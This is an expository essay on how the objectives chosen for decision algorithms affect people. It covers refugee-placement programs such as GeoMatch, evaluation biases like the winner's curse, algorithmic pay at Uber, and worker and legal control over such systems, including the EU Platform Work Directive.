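The objective depends heavily on what each country records. In the United States, the target is whether someone has a job 90 days after arrival, which Freund and colleagues say is the only integration outcome the country tracks systematically. Their Dutch data cover employment within two years. For a refugee engineer, a town with plenty of warehouse jobs might look best after 90 days, but a town where the engineer could requalify might look better after two years.

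### Letting refugees rank places

A refugee may want to live near a friend or a mosque, or may know of a job that no model could predict. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, designed a way to follow refugees' preferences as long as average predicted employment stays above a minimum. It works in four steps:

1. The government sets the minimum, and each family ranks the places it cares about.
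2. The program puts the families in a random order.
3. It gives each family in turn its favourite place, provided that the place has room and that the program can still assign everyone else in a way that meets the minimum. If not, it tries the family's next choice.
4. Families who can't have any of their ranked places wait until the end, when the program places them to maximise employment.

As with shift workers taking turns to choose, no family can gain by misstating its ranking. This holds only if families are indifferent between the places they leave unranked.

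The random order can make a big difference. In an example from the paper, each of three places has room for one family, and the minimum is a 45% predicted chance of employment.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | A (10%) | B (50%) | C (90%) |
| Family 2 | A (10%) | C (50%) | B (90%) |

If family 1 goes first, it gets A. Family 2 then has to go to B, its last choice, because sending it to C would lower the average to 30%. Giving both families their second choice would produce the same average of 50%, but the procedure can't reach that assignment, whichever family goes first.

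Acharya and colleagues tested the procedure on 561 families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. Each family could rank ten places.

| Assignment | Predicted employment | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences as far as possible | 41% | 25% |
| Employment only | 52% | 15% |

Following preferences therefore lowered predicted employment by 11 percentage points and placed another tenth of families somewhere they particularly wanted to be. A government could also choose a point between these extremes. The first small reductions from the 52% maximum would satisfy more preferences for each job given up than further reductions would.

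Even the 41% is higher than the 34% who found work under the officers' placements, partly because the program still used employment to place families who couldn't get any of their ten choices. When the researchers ranked every place for each family, predicted employment fell to 36%.

Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers assumed that each family would prefer the places it was least likely to leave within 90 days, based on what similar refugees had done. But people may stay in a town they dislike because they can't afford to move. When the researchers tried to correct for this, the pattern was similar, though fewer families got one of their top three places.

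Different families' estimated preferences were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, which helps to explain why only a quarter could have a top choice. Preferences were almost uncorrelated with predicted job prospects (0.03). Acharya and colleagues suggest telling refugees about their prospects before they rank places, which might bring their preferences closer to those predictions.

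An agency could also let families whose job prospects barely differ from place to place choose first, since granting their wishes reduces predicted employment very little. In simulations, this gave noticeably more families one of their top three places than a typical random order did. But people from some backgrounds might systematically have to choose last.

### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

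The assignment that puts the most refugees in work can also be bad for a particular group. Freund and colleagues imagine two groups of 50 refugees and two towns with room for 50 people each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of finding work in town 1 and a 70% chance in town 2. For members of group B, the chances are 20% and 10%.

| Who goes to town 1 | Jobs in group A | Jobs in group B | Total |
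|---|---|---|---|
| All of group A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Half of each group | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| All of group B | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Everyone is more likely to find work in town 1. A program that maximises employment gives all the places there to group A, because a place raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for someone in group A but only 10 for someone in group B. But this halves the number of people in group B who find work.

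Freund and colleagues' method guarantees each group a minimum average chance of employment, which a government can set in various ways. It could promise that no group will do worse than under random placement. In the example, group B must then have at least a 15% chance, which loses 2.5 of the 50 jobs. The government could instead promise each group the best average it could achieve with a proportional share of the places in every town. This also gives group B 15%, because its members are all alike, but it can give a group more when its members differ. The strictest option makes the lowest group's average as high as possible, much like the worst-off-first welfare function. That raises group B to 20% and loses five jobs.

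To meet these minimums as people arrive, the program raises the scores of groups that would otherwise fall short. It sends refugee $i$ from group $g$ to the place with the highest value of

$$(1 + \lambda_g)\,p_{ij} - \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the price of using up a place in town $j$ and $\lambda_g$ is the group's boost. With a boost of 1, group B's scores double, and town 1 becomes worth as much to its members as to those of group A. This method doesn't work reliably for very small groups, so a second version holds back some places for them.

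The researchers tested both versions on 1,175 US cases, grouped by country of origin, and 1,543 Dutch cases, grouped by age or education. Without a guarantee, the worst-treated group averaged less than half its minimum in several tests. With boosts, it averaged at least 91% of its minimum in the Dutch tests. In the US tests, where one country had a single case, it averaged at least 92% of its minimum with reserved places.

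These guarantees reduced predicted employment only slightly. Programs that included them achieved 95–99% of the predicted employment possible with perfect foresight and no fairness rule. The ordinary program achieved 98–99%, so the guarantee accounted for a loss of at most about three percentage points. The loss can be this small when people from different groups have similar prospects in each town. Suppose someone in group A has a 70% chance of finding work in one town and 40% in another, while someone in group B has 68% and 39%. Placing the person from group B in the first town, and the person from group A in the second, lowers expected employment by one hundredth of a job compared with the reverse, but raises the group B person's chance by 29 points.

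The method assumes the predictions are exactly right, so its guarantees are only as reliable as those predictions. It also places each refugee in a single group, so a guarantee for older people and another for women would not protect older women specifically. The government has to choose the groups and the rule. A director at COA describes the difficulty as turning fairness into "concrete programmable choices".

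### Spreading arrivals over the year

A town may have room for 60 refugees a year but be unable to help 30 who arrive in the same month. Maximising employment can produce such surges, followed by weeks when the town's resettlement staff have nobody to help. Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* reports that staff at Global Refuge used to prevent this by keeping a running tally of placements by hand.

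Bansak and Paulson treated each town as a queue and added a penalty for waiting time to the objective. At one penalty weight, waiting time fell by 88% and staff idle time by 76%, while predicted employment fell by only 2%.

Balancing has other advantages. If fewer refugees come than expected, no town ends up full while another has received almost nobody. The program also tries a wider range of combinations of people and places, so later models have more varied records to learn from, a benefit similar to that of the exploring program in hiring.

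### Gains that may not exist

These losses are all measured in predicted jobs, as are most estimates of what the programs achieve. The Immigration Policy Lab says that in tests on historical data, its algorithm raised refugees' employment by 40% in the United States and 75% in Switzerland. Such tests are a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new decision rule would have performed. Nobody knows how a refugee whom officers sent to Denver would have done in Atlanta, so the original studies estimated this with the same model they had used to choose the placements.

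Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that this makes the gains look too large, because the program tends to choose the options that its model overestimates, as with the jobseekers in Körtner and Bach's study. The effect is called the winner's curse because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalues the item.

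Suppose every refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in either of two towns, so no assignment can help. For each person and town, the model predicts either 20% or 40% at random, with equal probability, so its predictions are correct on average. The program sends each person to the town with the higher prediction. Three quarters of people have at least one prediction of 40%, so the predicted employment rate is 35%, an apparent gain of a sixth. With ten towns, nearly everyone has a prediction of 40% somewhere, and the apparent gain grows to a third, although the true employment rate is still 30%.

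A second model, trained on different refugees, would correct these errors, because its coin tosses would be unrelated to the first model's. But some errors are systematic. In a simplified version of another example from the paper, education helps equally in both towns, but nearly all earlier refugees went to town B, so the model has little data on town A. The model is designed not to overreact to scarce data, so it gives education only half as much weight there.

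| | True chance in either town | Predicted in A | Predicted in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Less education | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The program sends the less educated refugees to A and predicts that each has a 40% chance of finding work there. If half the refugees have more education, it predicts that 55% of all the refugees will find work, but the true figure is 50% wherever it places them. The model would still look accurate in a test on old records, because nearly all of those records come from B. A second model trained on other records from the same years would probably make the same mistake.

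Bastani and colleagues then simulated the US programme in more detail. They created refugees with realistic characteristics and 43 locations with realistic capacities, and made the chance of finding work depend separately on the person and the location. Some people were more likely to find work everywhere, and some locations raised everyone's chances by the same amount. Because each location had to receive a fixed number of refugees, no assignment could change expected employment. They trained the type of model GeoMatch uses on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to place 1,000 more. The usual evaluation still reported gains of about 60%.

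Other types of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones in this simulation. Ahani and colleagues, who developed Annie Moore, had checked their results by retraining the model on resampled data. This check reduced the false gains for some types of model but not for the type Ahani and colleagues used. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that any type is safe, because the ranking changed when they altered the simulation.

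The problem extends well beyond refugee placement. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of a data-driven decision rule, 53 relied on a model in this way, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to estimate their benefit.

The simulation makes a reported gain of 40% or 60% weak evidence that the real programs work, since the same test produces such figures when there is nothing to gain. As Bastani and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the programs are ineffective. The estimated loss in employment from following refugees' preferences may be wrong for the same reason. The model's errors probably inflate the estimate for maximising employment more than the estimate for following preferences, in which case the true loss is less than 11 points.

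### Checking the gains against what happened

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to GeoMatch's developers privately before publishing it. The developers answered in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-estimates the US gains using methods that draw on refugees' actual outcomes.

The simplest method uses data only on refugees whom officers happened to send to the place the program would have chosen. Those who had little chance of going there count for more, as in Li and colleagues' work with interviewed applicants. The result doesn't depend on the model's predictions, but it is based on few people. If there were 43 places of equal size, only about 23 refugees in every 1,000 would have gone to the recommended one.

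The other main method starts with the model's predictions and corrects them. If $g_i$ is the place the program recommends for refugee $i$ and $a_i$ is the place where the officers sent them, the estimated employment rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\, p_{i g_i} + \mathbf{1}(a_i = g_i)\,\frac{Y_i - p_{i a_i}}{\pi_i} \right].$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ is the chance that officers would send them where they did, and $\mathbf{1}(a_i = g_i)$ is 1 if that was the recommended place and 0 otherwise. If refugees sent to their recommended place did worse than the model predicted, the second term lowers the estimate. The method works if either the predictions or the officers' probabilities are right. Bansak and colleagues argue that the probabilities are reliable, because officers placed refugees without family ties in a way unrelated to their job prospects.

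The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. About 34% of refugees found work under the officers' placements.

| Data and assignment | Model alone | Model with correction | Actual outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| The same, with small places merged | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
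| 2016 arrivals, placed all at once | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| The same, with small places merged | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| 2016 arrivals, placed one by one | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| The same, with small places merged | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

Four further tests estimated the officers' probabilities from refugees' characteristics and used a variant of the correction method. Every estimate was positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but in four of the ten tests the interval based on actual outcomes alone included zero.

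Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models pull predictions towards the average and so may understate how much the right place matters. The estimates support the view that the programs help. If the gains had existed only in the model, they should mostly have disappeared once the researchers used actual outcomes, and they didn't.

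The size of the gain is much less certain. In the original data, the interval around the corrected estimate runs from a small loss to a gain nearly twice what the model predicted, which is too wide to rule out that the model exaggerated the gain by half. The ten tests also reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between ten separate studies. The published formula treats each person's placement as independent, but families move together, so the intervals may be too narrow.

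The methods all assume that a refugee's chances of finding work don't depend on who else is sent to the same town. A program that sends many similar people to a town with one large employer could leave them competing for the same jobs, the kind of congestion that weakened job-search advice in Denmark.

A randomised trial could settle much of this by comparing two groups of similar refugees, one placed by the program and the other by officers in the usual way. Switzerland began such a trial of GeoMatch in 2020, as part of a pilot that Bansak and Paulson say was planned to last three years. In early 2026, Bastani and colleagues wrote that all the published estimates they knew of for gains from refugee matching still came from models.

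Agencies that adopt the program permanently should keep some randomness in their placements. If staff always follow the recommendation, the records will no longer show how similar refugees do in other places, and nobody will be able to repeat even the imperfect checks above.

### The Dutch documents

For their critique of GeoMatch in the Netherlands, Alajak and colleagues worked with investigative journalists at Follow the Money to obtain 35 documents through freedom-of-information requests. These included COA's project plan, the program's technical documentation and a Deloitte audit. They conclude that GeoMatch puts total employment ahead of individual opportunities and makes placements harder for refugees and reception officers to contest. In their view, this threatens refugees' dignity and self-determination, and COA should reconsider using the program until it has dealt with these problems.

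Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that the pilot went ahead even though one of the documents warned that some variables clearly relate to ethnicity and create a high risk of discrimination. The researchers say education and work experience count for little, whereas it matters whether someone is Syrian, Somali or Kurdish.

The criticism about total employment is correct and follows from the objective. But in its summary, the university slightly misdescribes the program as giving a region to whoever has even a slightly better chance there. The program decides by how much each person would gain. Suppose one refugee has a 60% chance of finding work in Utrecht and 58% in Groningen, and another has 40% and 20%. The program gives Utrecht to the second refugee, despite their poorer prospects. People with poor prospects lose out when they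 also have less to gain from the better place, like group B in the two-town example. That may be common, but a guarantee for each group can limit the harm while reducing total employment only slightly.

The researchers also object that the program focuses on whichever family member is most likely to find work, usually the man. Freund and colleagues' version can have this effect because it scores a family by the chance that at least one member gets a job. Suppose a husband has an 80% chance of finding work in one town and his wife has 10%, while in another town he has 60% and she has 40%. The chance that at least one finds work is 82% in the first town and 76% in the second, so the program chooses the first. In the second town, the couple would hold more jobs on average (1.0 against 0.9) and the wife would have a much better chance of finding work. Acharya and colleagues instead use the average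 chance across the family, which would favour the second town. COA could make this change without building a new model.

Whether GeoMatch reduces self-determination depends on what it replaces. Under the old system, refugees in the Netherlands didn't choose their region, although officials had begun asking about their preferences in interviews. A program that followed those preferences among regions where a refugee's chance of finding work met a set minimum could give refugees more say than they had before.

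The objection about contesting decisions is stronger. According to the university, COA's staff can't see the program's reasoning, and the researchers say this eliminates human oversight. But Freund and colleagues say that case workers make the final decision. Both could be right, because a case worker who is free to reject a recommendation still needs a reason to do so. Showing staff and refugees the predicted chances of finding work in several regions would give them something to question. COA expects the program to help place more than 35,000 refugees a year, so even a small share of bad recommendations would affect many people.

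### Employment and social contact in Germany

Work is only one part of settling in a new country. Kappenberger and colleagues simulated what would happen to refugees' social lives if Germany replaced its distribution key, the Königsteiner Schlüssel, with a program like GeoMatch. The key assigns each of the 16 states a share of refugees based on its population and tax revenue. Apart from family ties, it takes no account of who the refugees are.

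The researchers used survey data on 6,312 refugees to predict who would find work or training, and who would have frequent contact with Germans and with people from other parts of the world. They then simulated arrivals from 2016 to 2021. One program maximised employment and another social contact, while both kept each state's share close to the key. The figures are changes relative to the existing system.

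| The program maximises | Employment | Social contact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +4.6% | +1.2% |
| Social contact | −0.2% (not significant) | +4.8% |

Maximising employment therefore didn't harm refugees' social contact on average, and seemed to help it slightly. But the benefits were uneven. The employment program widened the gap between men and women, and younger refugees gained more than older ones. It also assigned people with good prospects to states where refugees already did well, and people with poor prospects to states with higher unemployment. Gaps by region of origin, religion and years of schooling did not change significantly.

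The simulation also let each year's placements affect later arrivals. In the data, refugees living near a larger community from their own part of the world had more social contact but were less likely to have work. As simulated placements enlarged these communities, refugees from Western Asia, the largest group, became less likely to find work and more likely to have contact with people from elsewhere. A program that treats each year separately would not account for such effects.

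The 4.6% employment gain is far below the 40% or more that GeoMatch's developers reported. Kappenberger and colleagues think this is mainly because they used one model for the whole country, whereas GeoMatch fits one for each place. Separate models vary more, which makes the possible gain look larger. Bastani and colleagues' argument suggests that some of that extra gain is noise. Choosing among 16 large states also allows less precise matching than choosing among 40 towns.

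The 4.6% isn't reliable either, because the simulation used the same model to choose placements and to determine who found work. The model was also weak, as only 43% of its predictions that someone had a job were right. The comparison between groups relies on the same predictions, so it is better evidence of what an agency should monitor than of how large the gaps would be.

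## Who chooses the objective and who can change it

COA could make its placement program account for both partners' job prospects by changing one formula. Much of the software that manages staff is just as easy to change. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a proposal from a Brussels think tank, argues that there is no technical reason to leave workers' interests out of the objective. A system's owner may still not want to include them.

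Kasy describes how economists can start from a decision and work out the weight each person's gains must have carried to justify it. The more stable of the manager's two monthly plans, for example, might leave the employer $180 worse off and the workers $360 better off. A manager who knows this and still rejects the plan values a dollar of the workers' money at less than 50 cents of the employer's. Kasy suggests reading these weights as a measure of who has power.

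### Whether the market protects workers' wishes

In theory, an employer who ignores what workers want has to pay them more or lose them. The job applicants Mas and Pallais studied would give up an average of about $3.40 an hour to avoid schedules set by the employer at a week's notice. If workers knew what every job was like and could change jobs freely, a shop with such schedules would have to pay about that much more than a shop with regular ones. The shop would keep those schedules only if they saved more than the extra wages cost. Workers' preferences would then affect the objective through the wage bill, without a vote or law.

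Some employers offer better working conditions in place of higher pay. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2022), in *The Shift to Remote Work Lessens Wage-Growth Pressures*, surveyed US firms and found that nearly four in ten had recently expanded remote work to keep staff happy and hold down pay rises. But US workers with irregular hours earn less than similar workers, so higher pay does not compensate them for their schedules.

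One explanation is that employers have some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony power. Suppose that cutting pay by 1% eventually costs an employer $e$% of its workforce. If an extra worker produces output worth $v$, the wage that maximises profit is

$$w = \frac{e}{1+e}\,v.$$

When $e$ is 4, workers get 80% of the value they add, and when it is 1, they get half. The value of $e$ also determines how much their other wishes count. If staff dislike a new rota as much as a 2% pay cut, the employer loses about 8% of them when $e$ is 4 but only 1% when it is 0.5.

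Even where workers can switch easily, $e$ can be low. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated it at only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for many different clients. Estimates for ordinary jobs are usually much higher, so most employers have some power, but less than clients on Mechanical Turk.

Workers also know too little about other jobs. *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared what German workers thought they could earn elsewhere with estimates of what they could actually earn. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected a change of only about 1%. People can at least compare pay, but an applicant has no easy way to find out how often a shop's software changes shifts.

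### Algorithmic pay at Uber

The market argument should hold in ride-hailing, because drivers can log off at any time and switch to another app. In the UK, Uber used to set fares by distance and time and take a fixed share, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

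Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of their own data. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers request their data, and combined the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel.

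| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Including time waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only while driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time is included and by 3% when it is excluded, so most of the loss came from longer waits. The figures imply that drivers had a job for about 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% after it. Having more drivers available shortens passengers' waits and costs Uber little, because it doesn't pay drivers for waiting. If it had to, even a program that only maximised profit would tend to reduce drivers' waiting time.

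Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed. But its median share rose to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares and a larger share of expensive ones. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 per hour of driving in 2023–24, up from £8.47 in 2020–22. Part of that 38% rise may be inflation, because Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting for it. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

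The TUC, which represents UK unions, overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that dynamic pay reduces earnings and makes a stable income impossible. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as an influx of new drivers, and people who volunteer for such a project may be unhappier with Uber than most.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker still. A model trained on trips from 2022 did much worse at predicting pay in 2023 than guessing the average. But a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 fairly well, explaining about 80% of the variation. The 2022 model's failure may therefore be due more to the model itself than to drivers' pay being unpredictable.

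Estimates for the United States are more disputed. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, the business scholar Len Sherman put Uber's share of fares there at 40% by late 2023, a figure the company called "wildly and historically misleading".

### When a platform knows what workers want

In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could help or harm drivers. Suppose a platform learns that one driver will accept a trip for £9, while another wants £13 because it ends far from home. A program that gives weight to drivers' welfare could find the second driver trips nearer home. One that maximises the platform's margin could use the same information to offer the first driver £9 for a trip it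 would otherwise have priced at £11. Better data on preferences doesn't help workers unless the objective gives some weight to their interests.

The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls the harmful version algorithmic wage discrimination. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) defines it as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on things like location, behaviour and demand. The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, since these also affect hourly earnings. Dubal's several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers who were organising provide good evidence of how they experience variable pay, but can't establish how often companies look for the lowest pay each person will accept. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch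 said there was no evidence that Uber did this, but that its secrecy made the question impossible to settle.

Dubal argues that critics often object to errors in algorithmic pay systems rather than to the practice itself. A White House document on AI, for example, criticised cameras in delivery vans, which Dubal identifies as Amazon's, because drivers lost bonuses when other cars cut in front of them. Better cameras would fix that error, but drivers' income would still depend on a score that Amazon controls. Dubal therefore proposes banning algorithmic wage discrimination outright, with no option for workers to waive the ban. This would limit what platforms may optimise for, because they could not keep the practice by showing that it was profitable or accurate.

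A ban on personalised wages might not raise pay, however, because a dominant platform that had to pay everyone the same rate could choose a low one. A ride-hailing study summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* found that platforms' market power explains most of the losses to passengers and drivers, and that personalised prices can improve welfare. The study concerned prices based on passengers' data, so it is only indirect evidence about personalised wages.

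### The case for democratic control

Kasy argues that because companies mainly maximise profit, appeals to their managers' ethics will change little. Managers will respond if doing so is profitable or averts a strike, boycott or lawsuit. People outside management therefore need some power over what the systems maximise. Kasy adds that even if every manager were kind, people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives, a principle most democracies don't extend to the workplace.

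Kasy wants the people most affected to have this control at many levels, from the workplace to the state, and to have control over data and computing power as well. Giving each person property rights over their own data would not be enough. The Uber study helps show why, since no driver could have learned from their own records how the company's share varied across the workforce.

One objection is that collective decisions are expensive. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann argued that this helps explain why worker-owned firms are uncommon, especially where workers' interests differ. If 20 shop staff on $15 an hour met for two hours a month to discuss their rota, the meetings would cost $600 a month, twice the $300 that the more stable plan adds to the wage bill. Meeting once a year would cost an average of $50 a month. Annual meetings would also largely answer the complaint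 that democracy is too slow for software that redraws rotas overnight, because staff could set the weights and limits at the meeting and the program could apply them every night.

Evidence suggests that giving workers a formal voice does little economic harm. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on laws that give employees seats on company boards or a say through works councils, and found zero or small positive effects on both workers and firms. They suggest this is partly because these laws give workers little real authority, so the review can't show how much harm stronger control would do.

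A majority can also vote for something that harms a minority much more than it helps the majority. Suppose a scheduling rule is worth $5 a week to 12 workers and costs the other eight $30 each. It would pass 12 to eight, although the total losses are four times the gains. Limits that no vote can remove would prevent the worst cases. Groups can also have unequal votes, as in the food-donation project WeBuildAI. But an employer who decides alone can override both the minority and the majority.

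Voting by staff is less suitable for hiring because it leaves out applicants. Employees might prefer a program that favours their friends or keeps out people who would compete with them for promotion. A legislature or regulator would have more reason to consider applicants' interests.

### Austria's three groups

Public employment services answer to elected governments, but that doesn't guarantee jobseekers a say. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) examines a program that Austria's service, AMS, developed to sort jobseekers into three groups. The top group had at least a 66% predicted chance of working for 90 days within the next seven months. The bottom group had less than a 25% predicted chance of working for 180 days within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group. AMS planned to concentrate expensive help, such as training,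 on the middle group and give the bottom group cheaper support.

The model only predicted people's chances of finding work. The spending rule contained the objective, which was to get the most employment for the money, on the assumption that help achieves most for people with middling chances. That assumption needed separate evidence because, as Körtner and Bonoli point out, predicting someone's risk of long-term unemployment is different from predicting how much a programme would help them. In Körtner and Bach's Swiss estimates, vocational training helped people with the worst prospects most. If the same were true in Austria, the rule would have reduced employment.

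Critics objected that the model gave lower scores to women, older people and people with health impairments, and lowered women's scores further if they had caring responsibilities. AMS replied that the model reflected conditions in the labour market and that caseworkers could change the result. The first point was a reasonable defence of the prediction, but not of the spending rule, which could have used the same scores to give the most help to people with the worst prospects.

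In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the program, effective from the start of 2021, because AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for the profiling. A federal court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, partly because the lower court had not properly established how far the score determined caseworkers' decisions. The dispute stopped the nationwide rollout planned for 2021 but did not change the program's objective, and a clearer law and more careful caseworkers could have made the same spending rule lawful.

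### Denmark's other goal

Denmark's national labour-market agency had introduced an algorithm that predicts long-term unemployment from facts such as age, education, ethnicity and history of illness. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* describes a study in which Naja Holten Møller, Thomas Hildebrandt and Irina Shklovski questioned that goal and explored alternatives with job-centre caseworkers.

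Møller argues that finding a job isn't always the right goal, because people may be out of work through illness or a family crisis. For the most vulnerable, a better goal may be to establish quickly how long each stage of their case will take. An agency could measure this by, for example, counting the weeks before someone knows what support they will get. The proposal would replace the target variable rather than make predictions of unemployment more accurate. The study doesn't show that people would do better under the new goal, and an agency that adopted it alone might settle cases quickly but badly.

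Møller also wants caseworkers to have real influence over the targets. They know things about their clients that the records omit, and they can make a system useless by refusing to cooperate. Körtner and Bonoli report that Danish caseworkers collectively rejected a profiling tool because they disliked having to justify decisions that went against it. But caseworkers have interests of their own, such as a manageable workload, so consulting them does not replace consulting the unemployed.

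Changing the algorithm's target may also achieve little if managers still judge staff by a different one. Körtner and Bonoli describe an employment agency that began to judge its work by the share of people it placed in jobs. Its caseworkers responded by concentrating on the people who were easiest to place.

### Works councils and collective agreements

German employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement on when shifts start and end, how hours are spread over the week, and the introduction of technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can therefore influence a scheduling program's objective by refusing to accept the program unless it penalises late changes. According to CEPS, a 2021 law extended councils' rights over AI systems and allowed them to bring in outside experts.

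These rights have limits. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, although large firms usually do. A council generally can't decide how many people the employer hires, so it may end up bargaining over how to share out too few staff. The software can be an obstacle too. Arora and Calegari note that a tool designed for a US warehouse may have built-in assumptions about working time and productivity that a local manager may be unable to change.

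Unions can negotiate similar terms in a collective agreement. US employers must bargain over hours with a union that represents their staff, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. Such an agreement could affect a scheduling program in three ways:

- a limit, such as no changes within a week of a shift
- a price, such as $12 paid to the worker for each late change
- a weight, such as a penalty of at least $12 per late change in the program's objective.

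The limit and the price are easier to enforce than the weight because workers can check them against their rota and payslip. The union would need access to the program's settings to check the weight, and Arora and Calegari report that few companies let auditors examine their code. An agreed weight also has no effect if managers override the rota by hand, as they usually did at Gap. Most unions would therefore do better to negotiate the price.

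Some agreements give workers only a right to information. Just Eat's 2021 agreement with two Spanish unions entitles workers' representatives to learn about the algorithms that affect riders. That right helps them object but doesn't oblige the company to change anything.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as Uber and Deliveroo. It presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also regulates the platforms' algorithms.

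| What the directive requires | Who it covers | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Written information on the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | Everyone working through the platform | Nothing directly, but it gives people grounds to object |
| A human decision before the platform suspends or closes an account, with written reasons | Everyone, though some business users have no right to the reasons | Individual decisions |
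| Consultation before the platform introduces or substantially changes a system | Employees' representatives | The objective, if the platform agrees |
| No use of data on emotions or private conversations, and no predicting union activity | Everyone | What the system may use, whatever the gain |
| No undue pressure on workers or risk to their health | Employees | How hard the system may push people |

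The last two rows are constraints, much like California's new ban on reading workers' emotions. The rest mostly provide notice and review. Platforms must disclose the aim of any monitoring, but for decisions about pay and work they only have to disclose the main factors and their importance. A platform could truthfully list distance, demand and past behaviour without revealing that it combines them to keep pay as low as possible.

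Consultation means an exchange of views, so the platform can go ahead without the workers' consent. If it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for an expert to advise their representatives. Self-employed people don't have this right to consultation, so whether a worker has it can depend on whether courts apply the presumption of employment.

Courts can sometimes go further. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even through illness or a strike. The court objected to the system rewarding attendance without regard to why riders were absent. The article also reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers automatically. That fine concerned how the company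 made decisions, and a human applying the same criteria might have dismissed the same drivers.

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Germany's upper house had asked the government for one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan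 to weaken existing labour laws.

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The directive doesn't cover ordinary shops and warehouses, even if they use similar software.

### Putting workers' interests in the objective

CEPS's proposal of December 2025 covers ordinary workplaces as well. It cites a European Commission survey in which one in four EU workers said software allocated their schedule. CEPS wants this software to pursue workers' goals alongside cost and productivity. Workers could rate tasks, name preferred colleagues, and set a range of weekly hours and a minimum rest period. The employer would update these preferences regularly.

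Under the proposal, workers would also help design systems before the employer adopts them. Unions and works councils would get training and technical support, and would help decide how to weigh workers' goals against cost. Developers and employers would have explicit duties to check effects on job quality when they buy, test and use a system.

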